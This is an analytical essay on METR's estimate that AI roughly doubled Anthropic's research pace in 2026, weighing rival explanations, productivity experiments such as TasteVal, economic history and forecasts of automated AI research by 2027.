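### METR at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

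METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to real-world ability uncertain. AP (2026) summarized the estimate without the restriction to well-specified tasks, describing Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

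The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A factor of 1.9 means that in one year Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in nearly two years at its earlier rate. METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Only the first would make the speed-up smaller than it looks.

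The index has a weakness too, because comparing slopes assumes that ten points represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Anthropic's tests are also increasingly saturated, so the highest scores depend on fewer questions that still distinguish between models.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought other factors had probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, but researchers at the company described early signs of such contributions. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

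Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, and Cotra notes that it also includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% is therefore an expert judgment rather than a measurement, though it should carry some weight because it comes from people who saw more than anyone else outside the company.

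Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that document.

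The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The result surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also notes that newer, unreleased models raised an earlier estimate, published with one of Anthropic's models, from about 1.7 to 1.9.

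### Other explanations for the doubling

One rival explanation, suggested by nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI had a similar speed-up in 2024, which nobody credited to coding agents because agents were still poor. If the same training method explains both speed-ups, the industry's leading edge has sped up once, by a factor of about two, and different companies have reached the new pace at different times. This would also help to explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes everyone. The explanation fits METR's view of late 2025 well. It is hard to reconcile with METR's view that AI now causes most of the speed-up, but the evidence for that view is not public.

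dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and saw a jump followed by a moderate rise in speed. The jump came when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models than its earlier Opus line. After it, the scores rose 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump from building a larger model happens once, whereas a steeper slope carries on, so the difference matters for any forecast. But 1.63 is still inside METR's range, and METR had already argued against a jump with no change in slope.

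Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but disputes how much of it to credit to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, if labour and research compute both grow by a factor of 1.9, progress also becomes 1.9 times as fast. The extra labour alone would have made it 1.9^0.55, or 1.42, times as fast, accounting for 47% of the increase. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half.

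This doesn't conflict with METR's finding about training compute, because the compute used for experiments is separate from the compute used to train the final model. Public evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic did increase its research compute in this way. If it did, AI was still part of the reason for the purchase, but a feedback loop that needs new chips at every turn is slower and easier to interrupt than one that runs on software alone.

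### Three links in the loop

Davidson separates two conclusions that people drew from METR's study. He considers the new evidence strong for the first, that AI will soon be able to do all AI research. To assess the second, that progress will keep accelerating once AI does so, he divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks how much stronger each one now looks.

1. Better models provide more research labour. Davidson finds this much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in capability scores brought a large increase in useful work.
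2. More labour increases total research effort. The doubling happened without a shortage of computing power stopping it, which counts against the strictest view of bottlenecks. A shortage could still appear later, and Davidson always thought that version more likely. He therefore changed his view of this stage only slightly.
3. More research effort produces better models. This looks a little stronger, because part of the speed-up came from progress being easier than expected, as with reinforcement learning.

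If progress really has doubled, at least one stage of the loop must be stronger than people believed. If AI did not supply much extra labour, which is the first stage, then the existing effort must have produced more progress than expected, which is the third.

Tadepalli's argument weakens Davidson's conclusion about the second stage. Davidson assumes that only labour sped up, while computing power kept growing at its old rate. If Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, the doubling doesn't show that labour can achieve this without the extra computing power, and it is consistent with even the strict view.

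Davidson considers the evidence for continuing acceleration real but far from overwhelming. He adds that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration.

### Experiments on researchers

The studies so far infer AI's contribution from the finished models. Researchers have also tried to measure it directly, which has become harder as AI has improved. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 20% longer when they used AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that METR began in August 2025. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who refused probably benefit most from AI, so the trial would have underestimated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it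 couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

Other measures avoid the problem but are easier to misread. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in 2026 and found that the median worker thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR doubts this figure. At Anthropic, each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Thomas Kwa nevertheless argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that researchers are more than twice as productive.

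Anthropic also reported that Mythos made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means the company would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance in exchange for its technical staff doing four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post describes this as very unlikely. By Greenblatt's formula, a true fourfold gain would be enough to double software progress without more chips.

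METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned some to Fable 5 and others to the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

Random assignment makes this experiment better evidence of cause and effect than a survey. But it compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. It covers one task with an obvious measure of success, while researchers also have to decide which scripts are worth speeding up. It measured only active human time, so the result leaves out any extra computing power the newer model used. METR published it as an unpolished note on a trial of the method.

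Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a different skill, choosing experiments, in *TasteVal*. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. They recruited 24 experts and compared the model with the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, and the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, the leading model in December would have been about a quarter as efficient as the best expert.

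*TasteVal* is the best evidence so far that a fixed stock of chips needn't hold back AI systems doing research as much as it would hold back human researchers. A researcher who gets 2.3 times as much from each experiment is in the same position as one with 2.3 times as many chips, which by Greenblatt's formula would make progress about 45% faster with no increase in labour. But *TasteVal* has only eight tasks, and someone had already chosen the problems. Newsroom America reported that models did badly at the more open-ended job of designing new tests for METR. The record of doublings also covers less than a year, which is a short time to extrapolate from, and researchers will still need to run some minimum number of experiments, however good their judgment.

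### Productivity in the wider economy

A company that trains AI can use its own invention the same day, but the rest of the economy has been slower to benefit from computers. In 1998, Robin Hanson was puzzled that processors had become enormously faster without much increase in economic growth. He also pointed out that growth had sped up greatly over the previous hundred thousand years, although human brains had become no faster.

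The decades since have mostly supported Hanson. At one doubling every two years, computing power per dollar would have risen about 16,000-fold by 2026. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, American output per hour outside farming grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and by nearly 3% a year over the following decade, when businesses adopted computers and the internet. Growth then fell back to about 1.5% a year until 2019 and was about 2% a year from 2019 to 2025, close to its average since the 1940s. Computers probably contributed to the faster growth after 1995, but growth later slowed while computers kept improving.

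Hal Finney replied to Hanson that computers might still do too small a share of the world's total thinking to matter. He expected them to dominate it within a few decades, and to affect growth only then. For example, if machines started with a thousandth of humanity's thinking power and doubled every two years while humanity's stayed the same, they would match humanity in about 20 years.

| Years | Machine thinking compared with human | Total compared with the start |
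|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 10 | 3% | 1.03 |
| 20 | 102% | 2 |
| 30 | 33 times | 34 |

For the first ten years the total rises by 3%, too little for economists to notice. By the thirtieth year it is doubling almost as fast as the machines. So Finney's explanation predicts decades of flat growth. We would see the same if machines never became important, so we can't use the record up to 2025 to distinguish the two possibilities.

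Machines' share of the world's thinking was probably tiny. In 2025 Forethought estimated that the chips used to train a leading AI model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Even if each copy had done as much as a person, a few hundred thousand of them would have added about 0.01% to the world's workforce of around three and a half billion. Finney also required machines to have problem-solving methods as good as people's, so outdoing humanity at arithmetic, as computers had for decades, would not have been enough.

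By 2026 AI's abilities were no longer the obvious limit, but its use was still uneven. About a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16% of employees used it every day. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. These figures fit Finney's account if the share is still growing, but they also fit the view that something other than computing power holds companies back.

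### When people and laboratories set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for that view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that a computer can check and its results on open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence.

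Hanson had made a similar point in 1998. When Finney suggested that laboratories might one day produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them, Hanson answered that economic growth had long worked this way, because there had always been more ideas than anyone could put to use. On this view, a thousandfold rise in ideas would mainly increase the number waiting to be used.

Science already shows signs of such a queue. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science*. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones,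 such as testing and checking.

A laboratory that thinks of ten hypotheses a month and can test ten has no backlog. If AI helps it think of fifteen, it still gets ten results a month and the backlog grows by five, but it can now choose the best ten to test. Science can therefore improve while the backlog grows, though the improvement will be much smaller than the increase in ideas. The survey relies on scientists' own impressions, and two of the three organisations behind it sell AI or belong to a company that does, so those two have a reason to emphasise the hours saved but not the backlog.

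AI research involves unusually little waiting because its experiments run on computers, take hours or weeks, and need no patients or growing seasons. Slow change in hospitals and factories is therefore weak evidence that AI research will be slow too, as is a doubling of progress at Anthropic for predicting what will happen in factories.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, released its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) on the day that Kapoor and colleagues published their essay. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors put the chance that AI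 will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Their main evidence is the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Others have extended the same trend. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

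These forecasts don't independently confirm one another, since they all draw on data from Anthropic. They also depend on what caused the doubling. If reinforcement learning or a larger model caused most of it, the speed-up was a single step and there is little acceleration to extrapolate. If purchases of research compute caused half of it, the pace depends on how long Anthropic can keep buying. The strongest support for the forecasts is that people who expected less, including Greenblatt, made predictions that turned out to be too low.

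The forecasts and the essay also disagree less than they seem to. The AI Futures Project predicts what AI will be able to do, while Kapoor and colleagues focus mainly on how fast the world will change in response. An AI that outperformed every expert in 2027 could still leave that year's productivity figures almost unchanged. They mainly disagree about open-ended work. The forecast for 2028 covers virtually all tasks, so it requires AI to become good at choosing problems and judging results that no computer can check. The gains measured so far come mostly from tasks with automatically checkable results.
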